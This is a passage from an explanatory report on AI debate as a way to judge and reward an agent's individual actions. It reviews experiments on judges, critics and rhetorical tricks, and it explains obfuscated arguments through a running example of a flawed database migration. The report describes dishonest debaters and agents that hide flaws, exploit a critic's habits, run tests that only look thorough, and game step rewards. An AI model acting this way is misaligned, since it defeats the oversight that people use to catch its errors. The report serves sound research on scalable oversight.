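For the correct solutions, $TP$ is the number the judge accepts, $FN$ is the number it rejects, and $FP$ is the number of wrong solutions it accepts. For the wrong solutions, $TP$ is the number the judge rejects, and $FP$ and $FN$ swap values. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. The judge that approves everything scores 0.86 on the correct solutions and 0 on the wrong ones, for an average of 0.43. A judge that accepts 70 of the 75 correct solutions and rejects 15 of the 25 wrong ones is 85% accurate and has a macro-F1 of 0.78.

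| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy, in points (95% interval) | Verdicts that accept a wrong solution, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 16.0% → 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 18.3% → 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 27.7% → 18.5% |
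| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 13.5% → 13.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 13.3% → 14.9% |

Debate clearly helped in three pairings and made no detectable difference in two. It raised plain accuracy by about 7 points for the Qwen pair and about 11 points for each of the other two pairs that improved.

Most of debate's improvement over consultancy came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. Wrongful acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points as a share of all verdicts, but only 26% to 40% of the solutions were wrong. As a share of wrong solutions, acceptances fell from 61% to 33% for the Qwen judge, from 49% to 22% for Gemini, and from 70% to 47% for Opus. An agent trained with the best of these judges would still be rewarded for about one in five wrong solutions.

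Comparing debate with consultancy also makes debate look safer than it might otherwise. Opus 4.5 accepted a wrong solution in 16.0% of its verdicts when it read only the solution, 27.7% after a one-sided defence and 18.5% after a debate, so the critic mostly offset the errors that the defence had added. Debate still produced better verdicts overall than reading only the solution, because it cut wrongful rejections from 21.0% of verdicts to 0.8%. A shop that fears losing orders much more than it minds a slow query would have gained little from fewer wrongful rejections.

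The size of the gain also depends on the judge's instructions. In the original prompt for programs, the researchers told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example before deciding. When they removed these instructions for the first Qwen pair, consultancy improved, debate hardly changed, and the gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. Elasky and colleagues treat the lower figure as more reliable.

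The researchers tried the simpler prompt because the original seemed to make the judge invent faults. In one debate, both debaters correctly approved a program, but the judge overruled them, citing a bug that the preceding line of code rules out. However, the simpler prompt made the gpt-oss judge worse in every condition, so it is not a general fix.

A better judge gains less from a debate. With a judge as large as the debaters, the gain for the same Qwen solutions was 3.3 points under the original prompt and 1.9 under the simpler one, and the 1.9-point gain could be due to chance. Verdicts after a debate were about equally good in all four combinations of judge and prompt. Adding the critic made the smaller judge slightly better than the larger judge was in consultancy.

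Extra computation doesn't explain the gain, at least for programs. When two proposers each wrote and defended a solution, and neither criticized the other's, the larger Qwen judge did no better than with one proposer, and the smallest judge did worse.

### When a critic is useful

Elasky and colleagues attribute the split between the pairings to what they call a usable advantage. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims, not just summarise them.

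In the two pairings without a gain, the critic's macro-F1 was close to that of a judge reading the solution alone, slightly below it in one pairing and 0.7 points above it in the other. In the three pairings with a gain, the judge's macro-F1 after hearing the critic came within 3 points of the critic's own. Such a judge relies on the critic's ability, so it will probably miss most of what the critic misses.

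Claude Opus reviewed the judges' written reasoning for signs that they had done some checking of their own. Among correct verdicts after a debate, the successful judges had done so in 91% to 100% of cases. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of cases in consultancy but only 31% in debate, and the smallest Qwen judge's rate fell from 67% to 53%. These two judges seem to have checked less because a critic was present.

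One program had to build a tree with a given number of nodes and a given total for the sizes of its branches, but it accepted totals that were too small for any such tree. Without a critic, the judge ran the examples from the problem statement and approved the program. In the debate, the critic stated the smallest possible total. The judge then wrote a new test that neither debater had run and saw the program fail it.

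In the other debate, the program gave the wrong output for an input of zero. The critic pointed to this input but misstated what the program would print. The gpt-oss judge replied with a table listing a special rule for zero that the program did not contain, and approved the program with 0.99 confidence.

The migration debate has the same weakness. The critic's remark about cancelled orders helps only if the judge then reads the trigger. If the judge instead sides with whichever explanation of the trigger is more detailed, it learns nothing from the critic.

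This explanation rests on five pairings, and Elasky and colleagues call it a hypothesis. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so the data can't show whether one condition would be enough alone. Two of the three successes were on puzzles, which the judges found much harder than the programs, and general differences in ability could account for part of the pattern. A single model reviewed the judges' reasoning, and no human checked its reviews. The experiment could easily have missed gains smaller than about 3 to 5 points in the two unsuccessful pairings.

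### What the defender's replies added

Removing the speeches after the critic's opening made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. For the larger Qwen pair, removing them cut the text from about 60,000 tokens per solution to 31,000. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) also found that the number of turns had no effect on its score for debate, in a small test with 100 grade-school mathematics questions and one judge model.

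So the defender's replies seldom stopped the judge from accepting a false objection or persuaded it to dismiss a true one. There were few false objections to answer, since critics objected to a correct solution in less than 2% of all puzzle debates and 3% to 11% of all program debates. The judge could also check objections against the solution without the defender's help. In one puzzle debate, the critic misread a 6 as a 7 and called the grid illegal, then repeated the mistake after the defender quoted the row again. The judge only had to read the row to see the error.

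In the migration debate, by contrast, a judge with thousands of lines to read might not have found the trigger without the defender's reply. A critic that had studied the whole script before speaking would have mentioned cancellations at once, and the critics in this experiment worked in a way closer to that.

Replies therefore probably help most when the judge can't easily find the evidence that answers an objection. They may also matter in training, as they did for the weakened judge in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment.

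### Why earlier results looked better

In many of the successful experiments before 2026, the debaters could see something that the judge could not. Irving and colleagues had no debaters that could think better than a person, so for their 2018 digit experiment they used debaters that knew more than the judge. Only the debaters saw the whole image, though they could not lie about the pixels they revealed.

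A search algorithm, rather than trained debaters, played both sides in the experiment that raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% on random pixels to 88.9%. Before each move, it explored 10,000 continuations and used the judge to determine how they would end. When the liar had to commit to a digit in advance, the algorithm played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits, and the liar won overall if it won any of them. The experiment therefore shows how well honesty does when both sides play nearly as well as possible, but not that training would produce such players. It also lacked a consultancy condition, so part of the gain over random pixels may come from choosing informative pixels.

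The next experiments used stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words, which the debaters could read and quote but the judge could not see. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a survey from Google DeepMind, debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy in two early studies with human debaters and only one or two turns. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael recounts that his group then hired half of New York University's debate team and found that debate did significantly better than consultancy.

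Khan, Hughes and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Debate again beat consultancy. The judge became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning, but less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive. Michael thinks this contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because the AI judge in consultancy accepted almost any argument.

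These results are encouraging for any task where the decisive evidence is somewhere in a long text. But Elasky and colleagues point out in their review of this work that the advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the story. This suggests that some of the debaters' help came from finding the right passage rather than from improving the judge's reasoning.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested that possibility in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), which added tasks in mathematics, programming, logic and answering questions about images. On tasks where the debaters had no private evidence, debate did not consistently beat a judge that answered the question itself, and its gains over consultancy were smaller than for the hidden stories.

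The 2026 results may explain some of these disappointing results, since a judge gains nothing from a critic that is no better than itself. But Elasky and colleagues warn that their explanation does not carry over directly to earlier experiments in which debaters had to defend assigned answers. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* adds that the judge's own ability matters a great deal. In its debates about common misconceptions, judges with greater general capability performed better, while more capable debaters did not win more often.

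### People as judges

The judges in the proposer-critic experiment were all language models. People seem to benefit from debate too, but they start out less accurate than the models and bring their own prejudices.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for a true and a false statement about a little-known technology. They arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic, for instance that supersonic airliners never existed. Each person chose a statement, read one debate and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. Because the debate group started ten points lower and had more room to improve, the final figures are the safer comparison. Even so, 57.6% is not far above the 50%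 expected from guessing. A weighted vote among several people did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Language models gave mixed results as judges of the same kind of debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be chance. This matters for step rewards because a long task has far too many steps for people to judge. A model will have to judge nearly all of them, and it may not benefit from debates even though people do.

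An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), tested debates about COVID-19 on people and on language models that played people with various beliefs. After a debate, the people were right 70.1% of the time and the models 78.5%. The models may already have known the facts about COVID-19, so their higher accuracy doesn't show that they learned more from the debate.

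All these experiments assume that the debaters argue in ordinary ways. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one side uses a rhetorical trick. They generated debates about four detective stories, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Then they rewrote one side's arguments to include a trick and left the other side's unchanged. The trick was meant to help the side accusing the real culprit in half of the rewritten debates, and the side accusing the innocent suspect in the other half. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit.

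| Trick | What the rewritten side does | Shift towards that side, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Returns to information introduced early, to fix a first impression | 9.2 (−2.4 to 20.4) |
| Fallacies | Uses faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 (−3.9 to 18.0) |
| Jargon | Uses technical or legal language that adds no substance | 7.2 (−3.9 to 17.8) |
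| Verbosity | Argues at greater length, with an additional reason | 11.1 (−0.8 to 22.3) |
| All four together | | 8.6 (2.9 to 14.2) |

Taken together, the tricks gave the side that used them an 8.6-point advantage. No single trick had a statistically significant effect, and the study found no evidence that any was stronger than the others. Verbosity had the largest estimated effect, but the longer arguments also contained an extra reason, so some of that effect could be legitimate.

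The result applies to human judges. Liu and colleagues used six language models only to screen the debates, keeping a rewritten debate if at least one model moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away. Because the debates were selected this way, the models' choices can't show how susceptible models are in general. The screening also means that 8.6 points is the effect of rhetoric that had already swayed at least one model, and average rhetoric may have less effect. However, training would select rhetoric in a similar way, since an agent would keep whatever wins approval.

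People who correctly identified the rewritten side chose it less often than others did (48% versus 63%). Noticing the trick may have protected them from it, or rejecting a side may have made them readier to call it biased, since they were asked about bias only after giving their verdict.

The judges were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking second was an advantage in the digit game and in debates between language models. However, Liu and colleagues kept the speaking order fixed within each story, so the two percentages come from different pairs of mysteries, and one pair may have been easier.

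Among the people who explained their choice, those who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on motive or opportunity. This finding is informal and only a correlation, but it may be the most useful one for someone designing debates. Elasky and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their successful judges, which tested the program instead of weighing the speeches. In the migration debate, the equivalent of physical evidence is the text of the trigger.

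### From answers to actions

In all of these experiments, the debates are about answers to questions. It is hard to find a published test in which debaters argue over an agent's next step and researchers measure whether the verdict was right. The earlier study by Carro's group used debates about what a person should do, but it could not measure accuracy because its questions had no correct answer.

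How well the existing evidence applies to a single action depends on what the judge needs to find out, because one action can raise several kinds of question and the evidence covers some much better than others.

| What the judge needs to know about the migration | Closest evidence | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent's long record already show that an index would not be enough? | Debates about stories that the judge could not see | Debaters can find and quote the decisive passage |
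| Does the trigger cover cancelled orders? | Elasky and colleagues on visible programs | A critic helps if it is better than the judge and the judge checks its claims |
| Will customers cancel orders during the hour of copying? | None | Untested |
| Will whoever takes over delete the old table too soon? | None | Untested |

For questions about the future, both conditions for a useful critic are in doubt. The critic may be no better than the judge at predicting what customers will do. Even if it is better, the judge can't check a forecast that the migration will go wrong before the migration happens. In the debate about the tree, by contrast, the critic's claim led the judge to an input on which the program visibly failed.

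Debaters can sometimes avoid the problem by splitting a forecast into facts that can be checked and a smaller estimate. In the migration debate, the critic can argue that any cancellation after the script has copied the order leaves the new table wrong, without predicting how many customers will cancel. That claim is a fact about the code, and the shop's records can show how often customers cancel. That leaves a small estimate, on which both sides might agree. This works well for software with clear rules, but much less well for an action such as sending an angry customer a particular email.

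Elasky and colleagues advise designers to measure whether the critic is better than the judge on their own kind of task before they use debate to set rewards. This is difficult for actions because it requires a set of steps that somebody has already labelled as good or bad, and there is no answer key to provide those labels.

Even programming problems are hard to label, though they are far less vague than an instruction such as "Make the query faster without harming the shop." In earlier debates on a different set of programming problems, judges accepted 90% of the wrong solutions after a debate, compared with 30% when they read the solution alone. Elasky and colleagues blame the answer key. They found at least one fault in 57% of the 1,140 problems, most often an ambiguous instruction. In one problem, the instructions were to count both the first and the last date, so 1 to 10 January should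 give ten days, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten and the judge approved them, so both programs and the judge's approval were marked wrong.

Outcomes are a tempting replacement for labels, but they are noisy. If no customer happens to cancel during the hour, the faulty script loses nothing, and a key based on what happened would mark it as sound. To average out such luck, researchers could complete the task many times after each of two rival actions. Suppose the task succeeds about half the time and the better action raises its chances by five percentage points. For that difference to be twice its standard error, they would need about 800 complete runs after each action:

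$$2\sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.5\times 0.5}{800}}=0.05$$

Designers could use such runs to grade the judge without including the results in the agent's reward, so the runs would not directly bring back multi-step reward hacking. But if designers kept choosing whichever judge best predicted the outcomes, the outcomes would begin to influence the judge's approval.

A yes-or-no score also leaves out information that a step reward may need. When the reward is the judge's probability that an action is acceptable, about 30% of the actions rated 30% should be acceptable, and macro-F1 doesn't measure whether they are. Debates over answers, rather than actions, provide some encouraging evidence. *Empirical Progress on Debate* reports that human judges' confidence matched their accuracy better in debate than in consultancy, and Carro and colleagues found that highly confident verdicts after a debate were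 more reliable.

Finally, bad actions may be much rarer than wrong answers. For the larger Qwen pair, about 26% of the solutions were wrong. After a debate, the judge accepted about 33% of the wrong solutions and rejected 4.6% of the correct ones. If the same rates held for an agent that takes 10,000 steps, of which 100 are bad, the judge would catch 67 of the bad steps and reject about 460 good ones. Only one rejection in eight would be correct. In consultancy, the judge would catch 39 bad steps and reject about as many good ones as after a debate, so the critic would still be worth having. These false alarms are tolerable when the verdict only sets a training reward. If each rejection stopped the agent's work until an engineer reviewed it, the company running the agent would probably turn the debates off.

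## How can an obfuscated argument win a debate over one action?

A critic that notices the missing rule for cancelled orders can point it out to the judge. But a critic may have good reason to believe that a script will damage the shop's data and still be unable to find the fault. The defender can then present a long case in which every part looks right, challenge the critic to name the wrong part, and win. Researchers found these obfuscated arguments in debates about answers to physics questions. We can only infer how they would work in debates over an agent's actions.

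### How the problem came to light

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe tests of the 2018 debate game with people in every role. The debaters knew a good deal of physics and argued over the answers to tricky problems. One problem was about how the water level changes when icebergs with different things inside them melt. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The first judges, whom the team recruited online, were often inattentive. The team then accepted only people who got all five questions right on a critical reasoning test and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. These judges could follow an argument but were unlikely to know the answer.

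In free-form debates, the dishonest debater dodged questions, steered away from weak points and changed what its words meant. In the iceberg debate, "the iceberg" sometimes meant the ice together with the air bubble inside it and sometimes the ice alone. The team changed the rules to stop each trick:

- Debaters had to list their claims, and each new round dealt with one disputed claim, so nobody could change the subject.
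- If the claims were true but misleading, the opponent could dispute whether they supported the answer.
- A debater could question a copy of its opponent, saved at the moment of an earlier statement. The copy did not know which meaning would later be convenient. Since nobody can copy a person, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.
- A debater who wanted to choose the next claim for discussion paid a small part of its score. An honest debater could expect to win this back by exposing a lie.

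These rules help a debater who knows where the mistake is. The team then found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a mistake that neither side could find.

To do this, the debater starts from the wrong answer and picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts the claim, asserts that it implies the answer, and defends both assertions in the same way. Barnes and Christiano give a version in formal logic. To defend a false statement $F$, the debater picks a statement $A$ that seems to have a 50% chance of being true, and claims both

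$$A\qquad\text{and}\qquad A\Rightarrow F$$

Exactly one of these claims is false. If $A$ is true, the second claim is false, because a true statement cannot imply the false $F$. If $A$ is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, because a false statement implies anything. The debater can split each claim again with a new statement, and only one of the resulting four is false. After eight rounds, one of 256 claims is false, and nobody who is unsure about the chosen statements can tell which.

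An honest opponent who pays to choose a branch will probably reach a true claim and lose the payment. Asking what words mean doesn't help either, because every claim may be clear.

Barnes and Christiano thought they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had studied. They looked for features that would distinguish these from honest arguments but found no reliable ones. Honest arguments were also long, and less than half of one took about 30 claims. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater on a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

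This finding is not based on a measured success rate. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that the team had not robustly shown the problem by experiment. They had written a number of these arguments, looked them over, and concluded that someone could become good at writing them with practice. They had not systematically asked other experts to search for the errors.

### A false conclusion with no error in sight

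Barnes and Christiano define an obfuscated argument as one whose conclusion both debaters know is wrong, though neither knows where the false steps are. Only a few false steps make the conclusion wrong, and the argument is too large for anyone to find one by searching. Buhl and colleagues add that writing out the whole debate would expose the error, but that neither debater has enough computing power to do so.

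A well-known fact about prime numbers gives an exact example. Let $N$ be the product of two very large secret primes. A fast test can establish that $N$ is not prime without revealing its factors, and no efficient method for finding the factors is known. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe how a dishonest debater could nevertheless argue that $N$ is prime. The debater divides the numbers between 1 and $N$ into intervals $I_1,\dots,I_q$ and makes one claim about each:

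$$\text{no factor of } N \text{ lies in } I_1,\quad \dots,\quad \text{no factor of } N \text{ lies in } I_q$$

If all the claims were true, $N$ would be prime. The opponent has run the test and knows that at least one claim is false, but it would have to find a factor of $N$ to identify which one. The dishonest debater can make the claims without finding a factor. If only one claim is false, the opponent's guess is right with probability $1/q$. The dishonest debater can then split the chosen interval again, and after $d$ rounds the chance that the opponent has guessed right every time is $q^{-d}$. With ten intervals and five rounds, that is one in 100,000.

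The 2018 theory avoided this problem by assuming the debaters had unlimited computing power, so the opponent in the prime-counting example always knew which half to name.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that the example with $N$ would fool a careful judge. The honest debater can explain the fast test and prove that it works, and checking the proof is much easier than finding the factors. But the dishonest debater can then make the same complaint as the honest one, that the other side's argument contains a mistake it can't locate. If the judge examines a few steps of each argument, every step from the honest proof will be right, but so will almost every step from the dishonest argument.

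The judge avoids being misled here by knowing that one problem is easy and the other hard. An honest debater therefore loses only if it cannot convince the judge that someone would have found any error in its argument. Convincing the judge of this is often difficult outside mathematics, because experts know many things from experience that they could not prove to a beginner. Barnes told Filan that in a debate about mechanics, she might suspect an argument because reasoning about energy is generally simpler than her opponent's approach. She would have no such suspicion in quantum physics, and even in mechanics a judge might not accept it as a reason.

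The outcome then depends on how the judge treats unproven criticism. Barnes illustrated this for Filan with a debate about a plan, the closest she comes to discussing an agent's actions. One copy of a model recommends the plan, and another objects that it would give the model a lot of power. If the second copy can substantiate this, the judge gives negative feedback. If it can't, and the plan otherwise looks good, the judge accepts the plan. An obfuscated defence can win in the second case, because the objection may be correct even though the critic can't substantiate it.

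### Why a short action can need a long defence

The command that deletes the shop's old orders table is one line long and contains none of the information needed to judge whether it is safe. Its safety depends on every program that might still read the table, on the backups, and on what the next worker expects to find.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a debate about a software change in which this dependence matters. The critic says that a function returns the wrong value, and the dispute narrows to one call to a library, a collection of ready-made code. The defender cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the company's live system runs a different version, and the judge can quickly check who is right. The deciding fact lies outside the proposed change. Here the critic knows which fact to raise, but a large system has thousands of such facts, and a critic may not know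 which one matters.

For debates over actions, it helps to separate three places where the error might be:

| Source of the difficulty | Example | What a careful reading of the action would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A simple action needs a long defence | A one-line command that deletes the old table | Nothing, because the error concerns a program elsewhere |
| The action itself hides the flaw | A migration script of several thousand lines | The flaw, if someone reads the right lines |
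| A forecast rests on many assumptions | The claim that the new table will suit the shop for years | Nothing, because the error concerns the future |

A debater hardly needs to defend a flawed action if the flaw is hidden. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a post on the mathematics of debate, gives the example of Robert Moses, who amassed great power in New York without holding elected office. He drafted laws in which a few phrases gave him powers, and legislators passed the laws without noticing those powers. The post argues that knowledgeable lawyers would have to check the entire text of a law drafted by a language model before trusting it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the same danger in code, which may fail in a way that neither debater can readily identify.

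Moses knew which phrases mattered, so an equally skilled lawyer on the other side might have found them. An acting agent might likewise know about a flaw it put in a script. This isn't an obfuscated argument in the strict sense, because one side knows where the flaw is. But the critic faces the same problem as with an obfuscated argument if it would have to repeat hours of the agent's work to find the flawed line.

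A critic that finds the wrong assumption in a forecast may still be unable to prove it wrong. Much of what a trained model has learned is patterns that held in its training data. In principle, Barnes explained to Filan, a debater could defend such a pattern by stating how well it had worked on each half of the data, and the opponent could challenge one of the halves, and so on. In practice the debaters won't have this record, because an efficient model keeps the pattern and discards the examples. A defender may therefore correctly predict that the new table will suit the shop but have no argument that the judge can check, and a critic may likewise have no checkable argument against a wrong prediction.

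### Two hundred claims and ten checks

Extending the migration example shows how little the judge may learn from a debate. Suppose the agent has repaired the trigger, so the new table records cancellations correctly. But 200 of the shop's programs use the orders table, for invoices, stock, refunds and so on, and the migration is safe only if all of them work with the new arrangement. The defender makes one claim about each program, and 199 of these claims are true. The false one concerns a program that merges duplicate customer accounts and would now assign some orders to the wrong people.

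The critic has seen many migrations like this one and rightly believes that something will break, but can't say what. Checking one claim takes about 1,000 tokens of quotation and argument, so a debate of 10,000 tokens, the length that Kokotajlo suggested, has room for ten checks. If the critic has no idea where to look, the chance that it finds the error is

$$\frac{10}{200}=5\%$$

The other 95% of the time, the judge reads about ten claims that turned out to be true and a critic that insists there is an error somewhere. The judge would read much the same thing if the migration were sound and the critic were mistaken or lying. Suppose the judge began by thinking that a sound script and a script with one such error were equally likely. After ten successful checks, the probability of an error is

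$$\frac{0.5\times 0.95}{0.5\times 0.95+0.5\times 1}\approx 49\%$$

The debate has changed the judge's confidence by about one percentage point. The critic would need 180 checks for a 90% chance of finding the error. Barnes and Christiano note that anyone who can check that many steps could skip the debate and have a model read the whole argument.

The chance is low because the conclusion needs all 200 claims. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) compares two arguments for a conclusion that holds if most of a set of scientific papers support it. If a debater says that two thirds of the papers do, and the conclusion is false, at least a quarter of the papers cited in support must be misrepresented or wrong. Checking one cited paper at random has at least a 25% chance of finding a bad one, and ten checks have about a 94% chance. If the debater instead says that 50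 of 99 papers support the conclusion, a single bad paper could overturn it, so the opponent has to check all 50.

Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number, which is 4 in the two-thirds case. An argument that needs all of its 200 claims has a sensitivity of 200, and a random check has a 1 in 200 chance of success. They also prove that if the claim cannot be broken up in a less sensitive way, changing the rules of the debate will not greatly reduce the number of checks. The proof assumes that the rules treat human judgement as a black box, meaning that the debate can use people's judgements but not any knowledge of how people reach them.

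Critics usually know something, however. Let $p_i$ be the probability, according to a critic with accurate beliefs, that claim $i$ is the false one. The critic should then check the ten most suspicious claims, and its chance of finding the error is the sum of their probabilities:

$$P(\text{found})=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{ten most suspicious}}p_i$$

The table shows how much even a rough suspicion helps. For the last column, suppose the judge scores a sound migration at 0.8. The flawed one is expected to make a query slightly faster, so it scores 0.9 if it passes and −1 if the critic finds the error.

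| What the critic knows | Chance of finding the error | Average reward for the flawed migration |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 0.805 |
| The error is 80% likely to be among a certain 20 programs | 40% | 0.14 |
| The error is certainly among those 20 | 50% | −0.05 |
| The error is certainly among a certain ten | 100% | −1 |

The agent earns slightly more for the flawed migration than for the sound one when the critic knows nothing, but much less when the critic has a rough suspicion. So training can favour sound work even if the critic misses the error in most debates. This depends on the heavy penalty and on the agent being able to write a sound script. An agent that can't tell its sound scripts from its flawed ones will learn the difference only slowly, from occasional rejections.

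An agent can also learn to exploit a critic's habits. If the critic always checks the programs that handle money, scripts that break other programs will pass. The critic can guard against this by choosing half of its checks at random, which gives it at least a 2.5% chance of finding the error wherever it is.

The 200 claims are also a mild case, because a debate twenty times as long would settle the matter. A comment under the 2024 post suggests that weak obfuscation of this kind is common. A debater often gives the best answer it has found so far, knowing that more work might turn up a better one. An opponent with more computing power can usually win, and designers can test for the problem by checking whether the verdict changes when the other side gets the extra power. Factoring $N$ is different, because a critic with twenty times the power would almost certainly still fail.

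### When the critic obfuscates

A critic can use the same method against a good action. Suppose all 200 claims about the migration are true. The critic admits that each one is probably right but puts the chance of an error at half a percent per program. If the errors are independent, the probability that the migration is safe is

$$0.995^{200}\approx 37\%$$

Checking ten claims and finding nothing wrong raises this figure only to $0.995^{190}$, or about 39%. To reject the critic's estimate, the judge would have to know that the defender's claims deserve more than 99.5% confidence, and people can seldom be that precise about their confidence after reading a claim about an invoice program. In the honest physics argument that Barnes and Christiano examined, the largest disagreement over any final claim was between about 100% and 96%.

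If debaters state their confidence in each point, as Irving and colleagues suggested, the defender can admit small doubts, but the judge still won't know whether those doubts add up to a reason to reject the action. The defender's best reply is probably that the errors are not independent. If all 200 programs read orders through the same piece of code, one check of that code covers most of them.

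The critic may also build a long argument of its own. It could claim that the migration will charge some customers twice and support this with 200 statements about the payment system, one of which is false. The defender may know that no customer will be charged twice and still be unable to find the false statement. If it can check ten statements and has no idea where to look, it again has a 5% chance of finding the error.

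Training gives critics a reason to use obfuscated arguments, because a zero-sum debate rewards them as much for defeating a sound action as for defeating a bad one. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the critic complained about wording, which was a cruder trick than obfuscation but came from the same incentive.

If the judge approves whatever the critic cannot specifically refute, the flawed migration passes 95% of the time, but if the judge rejects every action about which a general doubt remains, the sound migration is rejected too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept a version of the second error in their proposed remedy because they consider it safer. Their remedy lets an opponent defeat a correct but delicate argument by assigning low probabilities to many of its claims. For an agent's actions, this error would mainly affect difficult work in large systems, which needs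 long defences even when nothing is wrong with it.

### What is easier about debating one action

The defender has less to explain in a debate about a single action than in one about the result of a week's work. A five-line script has few places to hide a flaw, so smaller steps reduce this source of difficulty, but they do not reduce the size of the system that the script changes.

Both debaters can also quote the record of the agent's earlier steps, which may help the critic decide where to look. If the record shows that the agent properly tested 180 of the 200 programs and skipped the other 20, the critic can use all ten checks on those 20, and its chance of finding the error rises from 5% to 50%. This advantage shrinks if the record is too long to search or if the agent has learned to run tests that look thorough but reveal little.

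The defender may not have to defend the whole plan, either. To justify copying the orders into a new table while leaving the old one in use, it needs to show only that the server has enough room, that the copying won't slow the shop down, and that someone can delete the copy later. The 200 programs keep using the old table, so this argument doesn't depend on any of the 200 claims. But MONA's approval also depends on how much the copy helps with the rest of the task, and it doesn't help at all if the programs can never switch to the new table. To estimate that benefit accurately, the judge has to consider the 200 claims now. Judging only whether the copy does any harm would postpone them, but the judge may then reward many harmless steps towards a migration that will never work.

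It is uncertain how often trained debaters would obfuscate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that human debaters arrived at the tactic naturally, and take this as a sign that training may lead models to it in some settings. A commenter on the 2024 post was more hopeful, arguing that an obfuscated argument has to spread the possible error over many claims. The commenter thought this was easy for prime factors but may often be difficult in ways that people can recognise, and that an invented story may soon contradict itself. The shop's programs somewhat support this view because they share data. A false claim about merged accounts might conflict with a true one about invoices, and the critic could find the conflict without checking either program in full.

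The limited computation available for each debate may be the most serious disadvantage of debating single actions. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a debate might verify arguments too large for a person alone, but that these may still have to be small compared with the computation used in training. A designer who holds a debate for every step divides that computation among many debates. When the shop finally switches its 200 programs to the new table, the action may be a single command, and checking all 200 claims would take about 200,000 tokens. The designer could do this for one command but not for every command in a long task, and can't tell from a command's length which ones need it.

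## Can the rules be changed so that an obfuscated defence does not win?

The defender of a flawed migration that affects 200 programs wins most of its debates because the judge approves whatever the critic fails to refute. Designers could change that default, or let the critic argue that the debate is too short to settle the matter. They could also let the critic question earlier copies of the defender, or reward it for estimating how likely a fault is instead of for finding one. Researchers developed most of these rules for debates about answers, so their effect on the migration debate is inferred and hasn't been tested.

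### What should an unresolved debate count as?

The judge must give the default verdict when the debate leaves the matter unresolved. Under "accept unless refuted", the action passes unless the critic shows a fault. "Reject unless resolved" instead requires the defender to show, before the debate ends, that the action has no fault.

The scores are the same as before: 0.2 for the index, 0.8 for a sound migration, and for a flawed migration, 0.9 if it passes and −1 if it doesn't. A short debate can settle whether the index is safe. The critic again finds the fault in the flawed migration 5% of the time, and every other debate about a migration ends unresolved. The table gives the agent's average reward under each default and under a third option, in which the agent earns a fixed 0.25 for every unresolved debate.

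| Rule for an unresolved debate | Index | Sound migration | Flawed migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept unless refuted | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.805 |
| Reject unless resolved (reward 0) | 0.20 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Fixed reward of 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

Accepting by default makes the flawed migration the best choice by a very small margin. Rejecting by default makes both migrations worse choices than the index, so the agent learns to add indexes even when it could write a migration worth four times as much to the shop. No default can reward the sound migration without also rewarding the flawed one, because their debates end the same way 95% of the time.

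The fixed reward puts the three actions in the right order, but only because it lies between 0.20 and about 0.26. At 0.30 the flawed migration would also beat the index, and an agent that can't write a sound migration would learn to write flawed ones. If the critic found the fault 1% of the time instead of 5%, the upper limit would drop to about 0.21, and designers won't know these numbers in advance.

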